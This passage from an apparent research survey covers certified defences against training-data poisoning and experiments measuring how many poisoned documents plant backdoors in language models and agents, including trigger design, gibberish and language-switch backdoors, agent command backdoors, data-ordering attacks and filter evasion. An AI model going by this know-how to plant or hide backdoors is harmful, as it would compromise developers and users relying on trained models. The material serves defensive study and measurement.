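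When labels are noisy, an adversary can need to change many more than N/n samples, so the conjecture fails as stated. Suppose 51 percent of honest labels for some input are "spoiled". A majority vote over n = 4,100 labels is right about 90 percent of the time, so with N = 1,000,000 labels, N/n is about 244. "Spoiled" leads by 20,000 labels in the full set, so the adversary must change about 10,000 to overturn a plain majority vote, which is about 40 times N/n. With an honest share of 50.1 percent, the factor is about 400. No constant multiple of N/n covers every case, and voting over parts can be far from the best defence.

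The conjecture also considers one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the conjecture may overestimate the overall damage from poisoning, because the poisoned samples that corrupt the prediction for one input may not affect the prediction for another.

Improving data efficiency can still strengthen certificates in practice. Wang and colleagues trained partitioned models with stronger data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10, the models needed half as much data for the same accuracy, so the developer could split the training set into twice as many parts. Certified robustness roughly doubled on CIFAR-10 and more than tripled on a set of German traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy. However, the models made three to five times as many passes over their data.

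### Random subsets and added noise

Bagging trains each model on a small random sample of the file, called a bag, instead of a fixed part. Suppose an adversary has replaced 300 of 60,000 samples and each bag contains 100 random draws. About 61 percent of bags then contain no poisoned samples. The simplest certificate assumes that a single poisoned sample gives the adversary full control of a model, so the attack can move at most 39 percent of the vote. If the winner had 90 percent of the vote before the attack and the runner-up had 5 percent, the winner would still lead by 51 to 44. The original lead withstands up to 331 replacements. Each replacement counts as one change here because the new sample takes the old one's place in the draw.

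These shares are averages over all possible bags, and the developer can only estimate them from the models trained. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10 to get certificates with 99.9 percent confidence.

Their framework combines bagging with smoothing, which means adding random noise to data so that small changes matter less. The developer draws a bag, adds noise to its images and sometimes its labels, adds noise to the test image, trains a model and records its answer. The most common answer over many repetitions is the prediction. An f-divergence is any of a family of measures of how far apart two probability distributions are, and total variation is the simplest. For Gaussian noise of size σ on the training images, an adversary who may move each poisoned image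 by at most r can shift the vote by at most

τ = Σ_s Pr[a bag contains s poisoned samples] · (2Φ(r√s / 2σ) − 1),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The last factor measures how well the noise hides s altered images. Without noise it is 1 for any s above zero, which gives the plain bagging bound.

In the example, suppose σ is 0.5 and r is 1, where an r of 1 is equivalent to turning one pixel from black to white if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The largest possible shift then falls from 39 percent of the vote to 28 percent. With r = 2 it is 38 percent, so the noise hardly helps. Rose and Oprea saw the same pattern on MNIST, with a large advantage over bagging at r = 1 that was nearly gone at r = 2. To cover a backdoor whose trigger moves the test image by up to t, they replace r√s with √(r²s + t²). They also use other divergences, which can give larger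 certificates than total variation.

An older method, RAB, adds noise to the whole training set without drawing bags. All 300 poisoned samples therefore remain, and the noise has to mask a combined change √300 (about 17) times as large as the change to one sample. A bag of 100, by comparison, contains 0.5 poisoned samples on average. In a test on images of ones and sevens, RAB could not certify any predictions once the adversary could poison more than 0.5 percent of the training set. The combined method still certified correct predictions for over 45 percent of images when the adversary could poison 2 percent of the set.

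Adding noise to the images lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Adding noise to the labels lowers it more, since the labels are the model's only information about what to learn. Label noise improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes. When the task was to tell images of ones from sevens, heavy noise on both images and labels extended some certificates to cover the replacement of 3.5 percent of the training set. The framework assumes the adversary can only replace samples, so the certificates don't cover insertions or deletions.

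### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in its data, and the same property limits poisoning. A randomised training method is (ε, δ)-private if, for any two files that differ in one sample and any set S of outcomes,

Pr[outcome in S, first file] ≤ e^ε · Pr[outcome in S, second file] + δ.

Here ε and δ measure privacy, not error. At every training step, a common method called DP-SGD clips each sample's gradient to a maximum size and adds noise to the sum of the clipped gradients.

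To cover m poisoned samples, the developer can change the file one sample at a time and apply the definition m times. If p is the probability of a wrong answer on the honest file, then on the poisoned file it is at most

e^(mε) · p + δ(e^(mε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Suppose there are two possible labels, the wrong one's share p is 10 percent, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.00001. One poisoned sample can raise that share to 11 percent, ten samples can raise it to 27 percent, and sixteen can raise it to just under 50 percent. The certificate fails at seventeen samples, or at two if ε is 1. Halving ε roughly doubles the number of poisoned samples covered, but it requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

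This group-privacy formula is loose because it assumes the worst possible effect afresh for every sample. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, instead work with the privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε, and calculate it directly for a whole group of changes. If the winner has a share of at least p₁ and the runner-up at most p₂, the prediction is safe when

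max over ε of e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ(ε)) + max over ε of e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ(ε)) > 1.

The first term is the lowest share the attack can push the winner to. The second is the lowest combined share of every label except the runner-up. If they add up to more than 1, the runner-up's share stays below the winner's.

Saxena and colleagues also get stronger certificates by treating each combination of additions and deletions separately, since the two affect DP-SGD differently. Privacy profiles of different steps can be combined numerically, so one certificate can cover both noisy training and noise on the test input. It can therefore cover backdoor attacks, which alter both the training data and the test input. They demonstrated this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, for both DP-SGD and partitioned training. As with bagging, the shares are averages over random training runs, so they can't be determined from a single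 trained model.

### Bounding every parameter that training can reach

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, certify a single model by tracking every value that its parameters could have taken. They keep a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, which coincide at the start. At each training step, they compute the range of gradients that each sample could produce, given the current limits. An arbitrary poisoned sample could have an enormous gradient, so training has to clip every gradient entry to between −κ and κ. If the adversary can replace up to n samples in a batch of b, the average gradient for a parameter is at least

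(sum of the b − n smallest lower limits − nκ)/b,

and a matching formula gives the upper limit. The parameter's own limits then move by the learning rate times these values.

Suppose the batch has 1,000 samples, the adversary can replace ten, and the clipping threshold κ is 1. Each replacement changes a clipped gradient by at most 2, so the average gradient changes by at most 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.1, this shifts the parameter by at most 0.002 in the first step. The ten samples could be in any batch, so the calculation allows for ten in every batch. After 100 steps, the deviation could be 0.2 or more, because uncertainty in the parameters also makes the honest samples' gradients uncertain. With batches of 100, each step would add ten times as much.

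After training, the developer runs a test input through the network while letting every parameter vary within its limits. The prediction is certified if the network gives the same label for all allowed parameter values. The interval calculation typically less than doubles the training time, and the method doesn't require training or storing an ensemble.

The limits can become too wide to certify anything. The calculation lets the adversary choose a different set of n samples for each parameter, although a real attack has to use the same set for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or fewer passes over the data, and that the usual loss for more than two classes gave weaker results. They also describe an exact version based on mixed-integer programming, which is NP-hard in general. All of these certificates assume that poisoning does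 not change the order of the samples, the starting parameters, the learning rate or the number of steps.

Since each step allows for any n replacements and any parameters within the limits, the bound also holds if the adversary watches the model and chooses each batch's poison in response. ServiceNow's *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* takes another approach to such an adversary, using a model that learns from one sample at a time, each with a fixed chance of being poisoned. The adversary sees the current parameters and can, for example, push an estimate further in whichever direction it has already drifted. The certificate is an upper limit on the resulting loss, and the developer tunes the defence to keep down both this limit and the loss when there is no attack. ServiceNow tuned it on ten Gaussian distributions and reports much smaller errors in estimating the mean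 than with no defence. The paper also suggests this approach for models that learn from human feedback, a far more complex case than its worked example.

### Counting the labels that would change an answer

One measure of a linear classifier's robustness to poisoning is the smallest number of training labels that would have to change for some linear classifier to fit all the labels and give a chosen wrong answer on a test input. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete. For small training sets, a mixed-integer program with one yes-or-no variable per training label finds the exact number.

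For larger sets, the method splits the data, solves each part exactly and adds up the answers. The total is a lower limit because any classifier's mistakes on the whole set are the sum of its mistakes on the parts, and it can't make fewer mistakes on a part than that part's minimum. An adapted learning procedure gives an upper limit. In one set of thousands of handwritten digits, changing two labels from 0 to 4 was enough for a linear classifier to fit all the labels and classify a test 0 as a 4. Across 15 datasets, the average number of changes was as low as 3 percent of the labels in some cases.

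This measure can overstate safety for a learner that tolerates training errors. In the food company's clean file, a cut-off that passes a batch reading just under 55 contradicts about 50 records, so the measure is about 50. But ERM selects the cut-off with the fewest mistakes, so the supplier only has to relabel a majority of those records. If the supplier relabels the upper 26 as "fine", a cut-off at 55 makes 24 mistakes and the true cut-off makes 26, so ERM selects 55.

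| Method | Adversary | Certified budget | Clean accuracy | Training cost | Prediction cost | Models and data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partitioned training | Inserts or deletes any samples | Median 448 on MNIST, 9 on CIFAR-10 | 96% and 70% | 1,200 or 50 models, each on one part | One run of every model | Small convolutional networks |
| Bagging with noise | Replaces samples, with limits on each change | Up to 3.5% of the set for ones and sevens | Lower than with bagging alone | 1,000 to 10,000 models on small bags | One run of every model | MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers |
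| Differential privacy | Adds, deletes or replaces samples | 16 in the example with ε = 0.1 | Falls as noise rises | Many noisy training runs | One run of every model | MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers |
| Parameter bounds | Replaces up to n samples in each batch | Depends on batch size and training length | Clipping may lower it | Usually under twice normal | One model, with interval arithmetic | Mainly feed-forward networks |
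| Online certificate | Sees the model, poisons each sample with a fixed chance | A limit on loss, not a sample count | Depends on the tuning | Tuning the defence beforehand | One model | Estimating a Gaussian mean |
| Label counting | Changes labels only | Exact number or a range | Unchanged | None | Integer programs for each input | Linear classifiers, 15 datasets |

### How a certificate can mislead

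A certified prediction can be wrong. If 800 of the 1,200 models misread a 1 as a 7, the certificate for "7" is as large as if 7 were correct. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, which counts only predictions that are both certified and correct. Measuring it requires true labels, which a developer doesn't have for new inputs. A median is also a poor measure of the weakest cases. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, half of the test images had no correct prediction certified against even ten changes.

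Certified accuracy can be too pessimistic about the overall damage from poisoning. As Levine and Feizi note, it is computed as if the adversary could use the whole budget separately against each test image, whereas a real adversary has to choose one set of poisoned samples for all of them.

The proof for partitioned training fails if one sample can affect more than one model. Levine and Feizi found that an existing training method scaled images using averages from the whole training set, even when it trained on only a small part. A poisoned image could then slightly change every model's input, so they calculated the averages separately for each part. Starting all the models from one pre-trained network leaves a larger gap, because the certificate doesn't cover poisoned samples in the pre-training data, which could affect every model.

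To defend against backdoors, the developer has to certify each input as it arrives, because a certificate for a photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover the same photograph with a sticker on it. If the photograph with the sticker has its own certificate and the poisoning stayed within the budget, a model trained on the clean data would have given the same answer. This protects against the attack only if the sticker wouldn't fool the cleanly trained model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states this assumption explicitly. A tennis ball used as the trigger would violate it, because it makes even ordinary ImageNet networks answer "tennis ball", and a certificate would then confirm the wrong answer.

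## Measuring how many poisoned documents a language model tolerates

None of these certificates covers a large language model against a useful number of poisoned documents, so developers rely on experiments. They add a known number of poisoned documents to a training set, train a model on it and check whether the model has learned the behaviour the documents were meant to teach.

A poisoning experiment can only put an upper bound on the number of poisoned documents a model tolerates. If 250 documents plant a backdoor, the model tolerates fewer than 250. If 100 documents fail, a more skilful adversary might still succeed with the same number.

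### Designing the test

The tester first chooses a trigger that doesn't occur in ordinary text and a behaviour to attach to it. The behaviour should be harmless, easy for a program to recognise and very unlikely to appear by chance. Researchers have used a burst of gibberish, or a switch from English to German. The tester can measure both during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, mostly from the web. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) explains why more realistic behaviour is harder to study. A backdoor that unlocks harmful answers can't be seen at this stage, because a model without safety training gives harmful answers anyway.

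The tester then trains several models on the same clean text, one with no poison and the others with different numbers of poisoned documents at random positions. Repeating each run with another random seed shows how much the results vary by chance. The tester gives each model new prompts in three versions: unchanged, with the trigger, and with a similar-looking string. If the similar string also sets off the behaviour, the model has learned to respond to more than the exact trigger. Ordinary benchmarks show whether the poison made the model worse in general.

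To find out whether the number of poisoned documents or their fraction of the training data matters, a tester has to vary the amount of clean text while keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of five sizes in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, but all on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Doubling the amount of poison therefore also doubled its fraction, so the experiment couldn't separate the effects of number and fraction.

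### The 250-document study

Souly and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they trained models with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each number, for a total of 72 models.

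A poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. To test whether it did, Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is higher when text is harder to predict. At a perplexity of 100, a typical token has a probability of about 1 percent. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text is then noticeably degraded.

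The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and the increase was above 200 by the end of training. It failed with 100. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the standard training set this is, and how many documents an adversary would need if that share had to stay the same as for the smallest model.

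| Parameters | Training tokens | Share held by 250 documents | Documents needed for a share of 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 5,400 |

The share falls by a factor of nearly 22 from the first row to the last, yet the attack worked about equally well in all four. In the smallest training set, which had 6 billion tokens, 100 documents had no effect, even though they made up about 0.0028 percent of the text, 17 times the share that was enough for the largest model.

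Extra clean text may have little effect mainly because it doesn't contain the trigger, so it gives the model no evidence against the planted rule. The food company's honest records, by contrast, contradicted the forgeries. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text, but this can't be the whole explanation, because quadrupling the clean text made little difference for models of the same size.

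The study has clear limits. It trained models of at most 13 billion parameters, and only the two smallest sizes got more than 20 training tokens per parameter. Producing gibberish is also among the simplest behaviors a model can learn.

### Count and fraction in other experiments

Souly and colleagues repeated the comparison with the switch to German, which requires the model to keep writing sensibly. They continued training a half-trained public model, the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, on mixtures containing 0.1 to 5 percent poison. The attack had similar success rates on models that had seen the same number of poisoned samples, whatever the percentage. The main exception was that models needed more poisoned samples when many arrived in the same training step, though an outsider's documents would rarely be so concentrated. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of separate steps containing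 poison also matters.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning. They trained Llama 3.1, an existing chat model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with requests it would normally refuse whenever a trigger was present. The amount of harmless data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 samples and hardly affected the result. According to the formula they fitted, the attack works half the time with about 17 poisoned samples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. (They warn that slightly different data could have led to a different formula.)

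Training settings can matter more than the amount of data. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial OpenAI model, the switch to German needed between 50 and 90 poisoned samples to work more than 80 percent of the time, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 samples. Changing only the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, changed the number needed in a set of 1,000 from 20 to 90.

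Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, further checked this with a behaviour that has no trigger. They planted comments that favoured one brand over a rival, then measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the favoured brand's version of a sentence. Poisoning 0.01 percent of the training text shifted this rate by 9.5 percentage points in a model with 65 million parameters. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 20 times as much text, poisoning only 0.001 percent shifted it by 11.2 points. The poisoned shares differ by a factor of ten, but the amounts of poison, about 260,000 and 520,000 tokens, differ by only a factor of two. Because the models also differ in size, this is weaker evidence than a comparison between models of the same size.

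### Whether complex behaviour needs more poison

Souly and colleagues left open whether a model needs more samples to learn more complex behaviour. Two later studies looked at agents, which are models that use tools or type commands into a computer.

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, in which the backdoor was a hidden use of a tool. The number of poisoned examples again determined whether the attack worked. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when they made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. That is more than ten times the number needed to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German. The difference in behaviour may not explain the whole gap, because *SilentCall* also used a different model and training setup and required the backdoor to work at least 90 percent of the time.

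Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned only the pretraining data. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents using clean data. The planted behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker. With 2,500 poisoned documents and a rare string as the trigger, the largest agent produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. This figure overstates how often a single attempt succeeds, because a prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command. An agent that produced the command in one attempt in a hundred would score about 28 percent by that measure.

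Other differences between the two studies may explain why these 2,500 documents seemed to have far less effect than the earlier study's 250. The documents were short, at about 200 tokens each, so all 2,500 contain about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier study's 250. The agents had also gone through all their later training, while the earlier models had gone through none. The choice of trigger matters too, since at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent the rare string worked on 10.5 percent of prompts, while a kind of text that occurs naturally in users' requests worked on 92.7 percent. Complex behaviour probably needs more poison, but measuring how much more would require planting a simple and a complex behaviour in otherwise identical runs.

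### What later training does to a backdoor

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers. Many then use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards success at tasks. Souly and colleagues' 72 models went through none of these stages, so their backdoors might not have survived in a finished chatbot. In a separate test, the researchers took models poisoned to switch languages and trained them to answer German questions in English. This cut the attack's success rate almost to zero in Pythia, and 100 examples cut it to below 30 percent in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

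Zhang and colleagues found that the effects of poisoning were more persistent. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data with one of four aims, then fine-tuned the models and gave them preference training. The poisoning still had a measurable effect when the aim was to make the model write gibberish, repeat a confidential prompt, or favour a chosen product or false fact, but not when the aim was to unlock harmful answers. The gibberish effect persisted even when only 0.001 percent of the data was poisoned, which is a million tokens, more than twice as many as in the 250 documents.

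Results conflict on whether preference training removes a backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training deactivated a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. In Hu and colleagues' largest agent, the backdoor worked on 92.0 percent of prompts before preference training and 91.3 percent after it. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports an intermediate result, in which clean fine-tuning cut a backdoor's success from 100 percent to between 7 and 20 percent, and reinforcement learning didn't reliably remove the rest.

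| Study | Planted behaviour | Later clean training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Switch to German | Answering German questions in English | Near zero in Pythia, under 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish | Fine-tuning and preference training | Up to 100% of prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Harmful answers | Fine-tuning and preference training | No measurable effect left |
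| *Sequential Data Poisoning* | Complying instead of refusing | Preference training | Deactivated |
| *Backdoor Persistency* | Agent backdoor | Fine-tuning | From 100% to 7–20% |
| Hu and colleagues | Agent runs a command (4 billion parameters) | Fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning | 92.7% with the natural trigger, 10.5% with the rare string |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a brand (1.3 billion parameters) | Fine-tuning | Shift falls from 19.0 to 2.6 points |

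Most of these results fit the explanation that later training removes a backdoor if it teaches the model the opposite behaviour. Safety training contains many refusals, and the German questions directly trained the model against the planted switch, but ordinary chat data contains nothing about gibberish after a strange string. The brand preferences are an exception, because they faded even though nothing in the fine-tuning seems to have targeted them.

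The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that backdoors grew stronger with size. With the natural trigger, success after all training was 13.1 percent in the smallest model, 51.9 percent in the middle one and 92.7 percent in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the reverse. Fine-tuning left about 40 percent of the original shift in their smallest model and less than 15 percent in the two largest. *Backdoor Persistency* found no trend, with rates after fine-tuning of 8, 20 and 7 percent for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. These experiments therefore give little basis for predicting the effect in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

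Testing at only one stage of training can miss a backdoor. Hu and colleagues' models rarely produced the planted command straight after pretraining because they hadn't yet learned the conversation format that agents use. The backdoor appeared only after clean fine-tuning had taught them that format. An attack's success rate can also rise late in training, as in *Backdoor Persistency*, where it went from 6 percent before reinforcement learning to 12 percent after for one model with 30 billion parameters.

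### How much text filters remove

Developers extract and filter the text of web pages before pretraining, so a model is trained on fewer poisoned documents than the web contains. Graf and colleagues estimated the difference by simulation, replacing real comments on archived pages with planted ones. After text extraction, 28.8 percent of the pages passed simple rules on length, symbols and repetition. Of those, 40.4 percent passed a language filter, and 47.1 percent of the remainder passed a quality classifier, leaving 5.5 percent of the pages.

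The poison had little effect on whether a page passed the filters. Of the pages with their original comments, 7.2 percent survived, which Graf and colleagues did not consider significantly different from the rate for poisoned pages.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, ran similar tests on real poison, including the output of Poison Fountain, a campaign that feeds faulty code to AI companies' crawlers. In a sample they checked by hand, 66.5 percent of the code documents had a defect such as broken logic. A public code filter passed 93.6 percent of Poison Fountain's code and 95.0 percent of ordinary code from the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the checked documents that passed, 65.2 percent were defective, so the filter had removed very few of the defective documents.

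Three public filters passed 0.1, 13.0 and 50.8 percent of the ordinary text that Poison Fountain also produces. They passed 0.2, 0.3 and 55.3 percent of genuine technical documentation, which has a similar format, so a low pass rate doesn't mean that a filter detected the errors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* also compared three published sets of poisoned samples with their clean originals, and the survival rates of the two versions differed by at most 6.4 percentage points.

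These were public filters, and AI companies may have better ones. The code test also assumes that someone uploads the faulty code to public repositories. *Anti-AI in the Wild* did find that FineWeb, a published training set, contains one page from another tool, which traps crawlers in endless generated text. Nobody trained a model on any of this output, so its effect is unknown.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish poison but kept about two thirds of the planted claims about brands. A tester who uses gibberish as the marker would therefore overestimate how well rewriting protects against plausible false claims.

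### What to record

Suppose the developer, who expects up to 300 poisoned pages among 10 million, plants 250 harmless test documents and finds no backdoor. If the developer added the documents before filtering and they survived at Graf and colleagues' rate, only about 14 reached the model. The developer has then tested the filter but learned almost nothing about the model. The record should give the number of poisoned documents before and after filtering, their total length in tokens, and their share of the training text.

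For each model, the developer should record how often the behaviour appears with the trigger, with a similar string and with neither, along with the number of attempts per prompt. If the rate on clean prompts is zero, the developer should also report how many prompts were tested, because a behaviour that never appears in 1,000 independent prompts could still have a true rate as high as about 0.3 percent.

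Researchers should list the results for each seed separately. Three successes in three runs are compatible with an attack that works only 37 percent of the time. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the rare string's success rate averaged 10.5 percent over three seeds but was 20.0 percent in one of them. They tested lower poisoning rates with a single seed and got a higher success rate with 0.0005 percent poison (1.4 percent) than with 0.01 percent (0.8 percent). On about 1,000 prompts, that is a difference of roughly six prompts, which could easily be chance.

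These measurements should be repeated on the same prompts after every stage of training. Training dozens of copies of a very large model would cost too much, so Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers instead plant harmless backdoors at several rates in the real training run. Each backdoor can have its own trigger, which lets developers measure the effect of 50, 250 and 1,000 documents in one model. The backdoors might influence one another, since a model that has learned one trigger for gibberish may learn a second more easily. Developers also have to choose behaviour that would do no harm if the triggers leaked, because the released model may still respond to them.

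## Checking whether a theorem covers a trained neural network

Developers usually train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the network's parameters after each small batch of samples. Most theorems about hostile data describe some other learner, or no learner at all. The work on arbitrarily varying sources is the furthest from network training. For example, *Arbitrarily Varying Remote Sources* (2018) uses Ahlswede's elimination technique to study the compression of data that the encoder sees only through a noisy channel, which an adversary partly controls. The goal is for a receiver to reconstruct the data closely enough, which has no direct bearing on how a model treats new inputs. Searches of the preprint literature found no paper that applies these theorems directly to trained networks. The comparison below is therefore inferred from the theorems' assumptions,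 and most of it is untested.

A theorem applies most easily to a trained neural network if it assumes nothing about how the learner produces its answers. The certificate for partitioned training depends only on the vote counts, so it holds whether the voters are linear rules or networks. Weighted majority also works if each "rule" is an already trained network. A company with 20 networks could use it to label 10,000 batches with an expected regret of at most about 122 against the best of them. However, nobody could run the algorithm over every possible setting of one network's parameters.

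### How many different samples there can be

The robustification lemma multiplies a procedure's failure probability by (n + 1)^|S|, where n is the number of samples and |S| is the number of values a sample can take. For a billion text tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, this factor has about 452,000 digits. The bound could still be useful if the chance of failure on independent tokens fell by a little over 0.1 percent with each extra token, since after a billion tokens it would be small enough to cancel the factor. But tokens in real text are not independent, and shuffling them one by one destroys their order, so a model trained on the shuffled tokens could learn how common each token is but no grammar.

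Shuffling whole documents keeps the text intact, but each document then counts as one sample, and there are about 10^4,701 possible documents of 1,000 tokens. Images have the same problem. A 32-by-32-pixel picture has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so |S| is about 10^7,398 and the lemma's bound is vacuous. Ahlswede and colleagues handle infinite sets of channels by approximating them with finite ones, but approximating the images more coarsely would hardly help, because there would be about 10^925 possible images even if each colour value could only be on or off.

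Their proof allows a tighter factor that doesn't depend on |S|, though they don't derive it. The factor is the inverse of the probability that n independent draws reproduce the exact mix of values in the file. This probability is lowest when all n samples differ, when it equals n!/n^n, so the factor is at most n^n/n!, which is less than e^n. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, this bound still has about 21,700 digits. To cancel a factor that large, training on independent draws from those images would have to fail less often than the draws pick every image exactly once, and no known result about networks comes close to showing this.

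Other results on shuffling and sampling depend much less on |S|, or not at all. After a secret shuffle, the first k of N samples differ from k independent draws from the same file by at most k(k − 1)/(2N) in total variation distance. For 1,000 samples out of a billion, the bound is 0.05 percent, whatever the samples are. Above about 45,000 samples, it exceeds 1 and gives no information. The independent draws also come from the poisoned file, so the shuffle protects only against a hostile order.

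The elimination technique also still works, because the number of random orders it needs grows only with ln|S|. For CIFAR-10, a list of about 4 × 10^12 orders adds at most one percentage point to the failure probability of a full shuffle, on every possible file of that size, and a 42-bit seed is enough to pick an order from the list. A billion tokens need a 46-bit seed, whether the developer shuffles tokens or documents. A 64-bit seed is therefore long enough if the software's shuffles are as good as randomly drawn ones.

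Blanc and Valiant's theorem on subsampling covers any algorithm, including network training. But even against an adversary who can only delete images, where the bound doesn't depend on |S|, a developer with a billion images could train on at most 21 of them (with an allowed error of 0.1 and the unstated constant taken to be 1). If the adversary can replace images, the theorem requires about 3 trillion images before the developer can train on even one. The conversion also starts from a guarantee against an oblivious adversary, and a developer training a network rarely has such a guarantee. A cleverer conversion is unlikely to help, because Blanc and colleagues had already proved that if any conversion works, subsampling does too, with at most nine times the error.

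For a random sample from a stream chosen by an adversary, the bound in *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* depends on the Littlestone dimension of the class of rules, not on |S|. A small network with a million 16-bit parameters can represent at most 2^16,000,000 rules, so its Littlestone dimension is finite, at most 16 million. But estimating every such network's error to within 5 percentage points would take about 9 billion samples, according to the simpler formula based on the number of rules.

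### The order in which samples arrive

Bounds in terms of the corruption rate η treat the training set as a collection without an order, but SGD can produce different networks from the same samples. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, trace this to one term in a formula. After one pass over the batches with learning rate a, the parameters are approximately

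θ − a Σ_j g_j + a² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k,

where θ is the starting point, g_j is the gradient of batch j at that point, and H_j is the matrix of its second derivatives. The first sum is the same in any order. The double sum pairs each batch with the ones before it, so it changes with the order, and it matters more when the learning rate is high.

Their adversary leaves every image and label unchanged and controls only when the network trains on them. An ordinary network classified 90.5 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Rearranging whole batches lowered this to between 78 and 80 percent, and rearranging individual images lowered it to between 26 and 31 percent. Those low figures come from the first pass, while the adversary was still observing the data. In nearly all later passes, the network did little better than guessing. On a set of news articles, rearranging whole batches made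 almost no difference, but rearranging individual articles cut accuracy from 91 percent to between 57 and 89 percent, depending on the order. The adversary could also plant a backdoor by choosing which genuine images went into a batch. When the adversary had no access to the model, the backdoor worked 68 percent of the time on average, compared with 99 percent for ordinary poisoned images.

No sample in these experiments was false, so η was zero. A bound that depends only on η and the sample size therefore can't hold for SGD under every ordering of the samples.

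A supplier who only hands over a file can't carry out this attack if the developer shuffles the file afterwards and again before each pass. The adversary in the experiments controls the storage system or the data-loading code, and so acts after the shuffle. Shumailov and colleagues note that developers rarely check whether their sampling is random. A developer can check by logging the order in which samples reach the network and comparing it with the order the seed should have produced. The experiments used fairly small image networks and a simple text classifier, so they give little idea of how much damage an adversarial order could do to a large language model.

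### Training without exact error minimisation

The 2η bound for ERM doesn't apply directly to network training, because gradient descent on a non-convex loss may not find the network with the lowest training error. But the argument behind the bound also shows that a network that mislabels a share τ of the training file mislabels at most a share τ + η of the original honest sample, however the developer trained it. If τ is 0.5 percent and η is 1 percent, the network mislabels at most 1.5 percent of the honest sample.

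The argument fails at the next step, from error on the honest sample to error on new inputs. ERM theory bounds the gap between these errors using the size of the class. For a million 16-bit parameters and 50,000 images, the standard bound is above 10, which guarantees nothing because no error can exceed 1. The gap can also be large in practice. When Shumailov and colleagues rearranged whole batches of CIFAR-10, the networks fitted more than 99 percent of the training images, compared with 95.5 percent for the ordinary network, but were 11 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new images.

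A trusted test set is enough to estimate a trained network's average error, without any theorem about training. With 10,000 genuine inputs that the adversary has never touched, the measured error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true error, with 95 percent confidence.

The randomised learners with errors of 3η/2 and η are a worse fit for neural networks because they may call ERM thousands of times or more, and each call is a full training run.

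### Unknown quantities

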